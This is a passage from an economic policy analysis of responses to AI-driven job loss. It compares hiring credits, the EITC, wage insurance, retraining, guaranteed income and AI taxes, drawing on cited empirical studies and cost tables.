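A more basic weakness for automation is that the credit helps a firm choosing between a new machine and a new employee, but not one deciding whether to replace the people it has. The retailer in the earlier example employed 100 customer service agents and could replace 40 of them with AI. If it kept all 100, its headcount wouldn't rise, so it would get no credit.

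The old rules discouraged layoffs somewhat, because a firm that cut its staff within two or three years had to repay credits. The revision abolished the repayment, so a firm that later automates the subsidized jobs loses only the future credits for them. That may make firms more willing to hire, but also make it cheaper to replace the new employees later.

The same reform extended South Korea's most generous research credits to AI, including AI agents. Large firms can recover 30 to 40 percent of their spending on AI research, and small firms 40 to 50 percent. The government is thus subsidising both new employees and the development of software that may do their work. The credit runs until the end of 2028. Firms will first claim the new amounts in their tax returns for 2026, so it is too early to see results.

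### Tax credits paid to workers

The US Earned Income Tax Credit goes to low-income workers, mainly those with children, instead of to their employers. It rises with earnings up to a limit and shrinks at higher incomes. Because people get it only if they work, economists expect it to draw people into jobs, but they disagree about how strongly.

The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) reviews this research and finds general agreement that a higher return to work increases employment. The return to work is the extra income someone has from working, after taxes and benefits. Estimates of the elasticity range from 0.42 to 2.05, which means that a credit that raises the return to work by 10 percent would increase employment among eligible people by about 4 to 20 percent.

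Kleven (2019), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, doubts that the earned income tax credit has much effect on whether people work. He studied every federal and state expansion of the credit since 1975 and ran about 500 comparisons, using different samples, comparison groups and measures of work. When he left out the 1993 federal expansion, the results clustered evenly around zero.

Single mothers' employment rose sharply after the 1993 expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit, but welfare reform and an economic boom came at about the same time. The differences by family size fit welfare reform better than the credit. Relative to single women without children, employment rose by about 10 percentage points for mothers of one child and almost 30 for mothers of four or more. The credit treated families with two children and families with four alike, but larger families had relied more on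 welfare and so lost more when it became harder to get.

Schanzenbach and Strain (2021), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, also looked at all the federal expansions since 1975 and reached the opposite conclusion, that they robustly increase employment. Two randomized trials of a similar credit for workers without dependent children are probably a better guide to how someone displaced by AI would respond. Kleven reports that the New York trial had a modest effect on employment and the Atlanta trial had no significant effect. His own results cover only the first years after each federal expansion, so a slower response is possible.

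A credit paid to workers can also make them cheaper to employ. If it draws more people into the labour market, they compete for jobs and wages fall. Equitable Growth's *The upside of expanding access to the Earned Income Tax Credit* cites an estimate by the economist Jesse Rothstein that employers capture about 36 percent of the credit's value. If the credit were worth 10 percent of pay, wages would fall by about 3.6 percent, giving firms about the same incentive to choose people over machines as a 3.7 percent tax on machines.

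Low-paid workers who don't qualify for the credit would be worse off because their wages would fall too. If Kleven is right that few people enter work because of the credit, wages would hardly fall and firms would have no new reason to choose people over machines.

A negative income tax has the opposite effect and raises wages. It pays most to people with no earnings and less as they earn more, so some people work less and employers have to pay more to attract staff. In *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, Rothstein (2009) calculated that, under his preferred assumptions, a dollar spent on a negative income tax raises after-tax incomes by $1.39, compared with $0.73 for a dollar spent on the existing Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). But the higher wages would also give firms more reason to automate.

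### Wage insurance

Other policies help workers who lose their jobs instead of trying to preserve those jobs. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their next job pays less than their last one. The United States offered it until 2022 through Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job received $5,000 a year. For most of the programme's history, workers could receive no more than $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

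In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit to measure the effect. They followed 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, they subtracted the difference they found at the same age among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed.

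Over the first two years, people who qualified for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than people just too young to qualify. The gap closed after four years, by which time those who qualified had earned over $18,000 more than the younger group's average of $68,630. Most of the extra earnings came from returning to work about three months sooner. They didn't end up in worse jobs, perhaps because people who search for longer tend to get lower offers.

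The wage insurance programme seems to have paid for itself. At the tax rates Hyman and colleagues use, $18,000 of extra earnings produces about $4,900 in income and payroll tax, and three fewer months of unemployment benefit save up to $5,000. The average recipient got $5,600, and many eligible workers received nothing. But fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants qualified. If millions of people had wage insurance, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other job seekers, and the savings would shrink.

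Earlier trials were less encouraging. A Canadian trial had modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few eligible people joined a German scheme, which required them to apply before starting a new job.

Wage insurance doesn't slow automation. The government pays it without involving employers, who don't know which applicants qualify, so it doesn't change what a worker costs a firm. It could speed automation up slightly. In the ten-firm example based on *The AI Layoff Trap*, laid-off workers recovered half their pay, and each firm automated 47.5 percent of its tasks. If wage insurance covered half of the pay they still lost, firms would lose fewer sales when they laid people off and would automate 48.75 percent. But the best share for all ten firms together would rise from 25 to 37.5 percent, so the tax needed to close the gap between the two shares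 would halve.

Wage insurance also pays nothing until someone finds a job, so it doesn't solve the problem in Beraja and Zorzi's model, where displaced workers run short of money while out of work. It also can't cover graduates who were never hired, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

### Retraining

Most people in Trade Adjustment Assistance got retraining and extended unemployment benefits instead. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used data on 300,000 people to compare similar workers who did and didn't get this help. He could do this because some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, and which investigator handled a case was close to random.

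Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who hadn't retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. By the tenth year, though, their annual earnings were no higher. Hyman attributes this to their new skills going out of date. If AI makes skills go out of date faster, the gains could fade sooner.

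Retraining was also expensive: the programme spent an average of $50,000 per person over two years, with $10,000 a year going to training and $15,000 a year to benefits. Hyman estimates a yearly return between zero and 9.1 percent, and regards this as a lower bound, partly because not everyone who qualified took up the help. An earlier official evaluation found little effect, but it followed people who finished their training during the recession that began in 2007.

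In areas with high unemployment, retrained workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. Changing industry matters for automation because workers whose occupation is shrinking everywhere have to find a different kind of work. Wage insurance did not affect how many people changed industry, but Hyman and colleagues studied people around age 50, who have fewer years to benefit from a new career.

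The programme had only 21,286 participants in 2021, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that it missed many of the workers it was meant for. To qualify, workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign competition, and about 39 percent of applications failed. Investigators had to use judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and a programme for people displaced by AI would need similar judgements.

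Retraining doesn't make workers cheaper relative to machines. Hyman notes that firms might lay off more people if they know the government will support those workers, in which case the programme would slightly speed up automation. Congress is also considering help for people who still have jobs. According to Osmonbekov, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would refund 30 percent of what a company spends on training its staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. That would encourage firms to adopt AI, but for use by their existing employees.

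### Cash without conditions

A transfer is a payment to a household that doesn't depend on its members working, so it can reach people the other policies miss, including those who never found a first job. The best evidence on how transfers affect work comes from a randomized trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). For three years, 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month and another 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

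People who got the larger payment were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and their yearly income from other sources was about $1,800 lower. Their partners also worked less. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that such payments let people hold out for a better job, an effect supporters often hope for. Recipients took slightly longer to find work but didn't get better jobs, and the trial rules out a wage gain of more than 60 cents. Some younger recipients may have spent more time in education.

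Other trials had better results for employment. An American Enterprise Institute paper, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), found that the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomized pilots. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for such payments, argues from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment.

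The size of the payments may explain part of the difference. The 122 pilots in the first review paid an average of about $12,000 per person in total, a third of what people received in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues. Most of the pilots were also small, with about 330 recipients each, so their results are less precise. The fall in work in the larger trial is therefore more credible evidence of how people would respond to a payment they could nearly live on.

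How much that fall matters depends on the job market. If AI has left more people looking for work than there are jobs, one person who stops looking makes room for another. Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that a basic income can't slow automation concerns lost sales, but a basic income could also affect wages. If everyone received the money and worked a little less, employers would have to pay more, which would make machines slightly more attractive. A trial with 1,000 recipients is too small to show this effect on wages.

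### When the subsidy has to cover most of the wage

As AI gets cheaper, keeping a person in the job takes a larger subsidy. The retailer's agents cost $45,000 a year each, and AI does one agent's work for $10,000. The table shows what would make the retailer indifferent between an agent and AI at this and other AI prices.

| Yearly cost of AI for one agent's work | Tax on AI | Wage subsidy | Subsidy per agent |
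|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 12.5% | 11% | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 350% | 78% | $35,000 |
| $5,000 | 800% | 89% | $40,000 |
| $1,000 | 4,400% | 98% | $44,000 |

If AI cost $10,000, the government would pay $35,000 a year to have a person do work worth $10,000. It could instead let the retailer use AI and give the $35,000 to the agent. The budget and the retailer would be no worse off, while the agent would lose $5,000 of a $40,000 salary but receive the other $35,000 without having to work.

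Most people would probably accept that trade if money and time were all that mattered. Hyman and colleagues value each dollar a jobless person earns at 60 cents, because earning it takes up free time. By that measure, the $40,000 salary is worth $24,000 to the agent, much less than the $35,000 payment. Any useful work the agent then chose to do would be a further gain.

But the estimate concerns individual job seekers in a society where most adults work. It is little evidence of how people would live if a large share of them had no prospect of a job. A subsidised job may also be worth keeping if it trains someone for work that AI can't do, as a junior lawyer's job might. And voters may be willing to pay for jobs but not for transfers of the same size. These are reasons to subsidise particular jobs, and they get weaker as the subsidy approaches the whole wage.

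An automation tax is no better at these prices, since a tax high enough to keep the agents employed would raise no revenue and shoppers would pay for it.

### Where the money comes from

Greg Casar's bill would tax AI revenue at 3 percent, raising $3 billion for every $100 billion of revenue. The next table shows what that would fund, based on the costs of the programmes above before any savings.

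| Use of the money | Cost per person | People covered by $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | $5,600 in total | 536,000 |
| Guaranteed income of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | 250,000 |
| Retraining with benefits | $50,000 in total | 60,000 |
| An extra job through a payroll tax cut like Sweden's | About $200,000 a year | 15,000 |

The programmes in the table serve different purposes, since wage insurance only tops up the pay of people who have already found work. But judging by the table, a small AI tax could pay for a large wage insurance programme and not much else. Giving $12,000 a year to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion. To raise that much, a 3 percent tax would need more than $100 trillion of AI revenue, which is close to the annual output of the world.

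Large transfers and large wage subsidies therefore both need a broad tax, such as the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood favour. If the government raised payroll taxes on some workers to subsidise others, employers would have more reason to replace the first group with machines, and most countries already tax workers more heavily than machines. Paying for the subsidy with a sales tax avoids this. It also brings the policy closer to an automation tax, as the warehouse example showed, except that the government doesn't have to decide which machines count as automation.

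The choice between these policies depends on how much cheaper machines are than people and on what displaced workers can do next.

| Policy | Effect on the pace of adoption | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Slows it, but only by days or weeks for AI at the rates in current bills | The machine is barely cheaper, and customers can't buy elsewhere | Higher costs can reduce sales and jobs |
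| Wage subsidy to employers | Favours workers as much as an equivalent tax, but growing firms may buy more machines | Many people are out of work, and the subsidy targets them | Most of the money goes to jobs that would have existed anyway |
| Credit for added staff | Slows it only where a firm is about to hire | A growing firm is choosing between a machine and a new employee | It pays nothing to a firm for keeping staff it could replace |
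| Tax credit for low-paid workers | Slows it slightly if wages fall | Jobs are available but pay badly | It may draw few people into work, and it gives nothing to people without jobs |
| Wage insurance | None, or slightly faster | An older worker can find a job at lower pay | It gives nothing to people who find no job or never had one |
| Retraining | None, or slightly faster if firms lay people off more readily | The new skills stay in demand for many years | The gains fade as the skills go out of date |
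| Guaranteed income | None, or slightly faster if wages rise | AI has left little paid work for people to do | It costs far more than an AI tax would raise, and some people work less |
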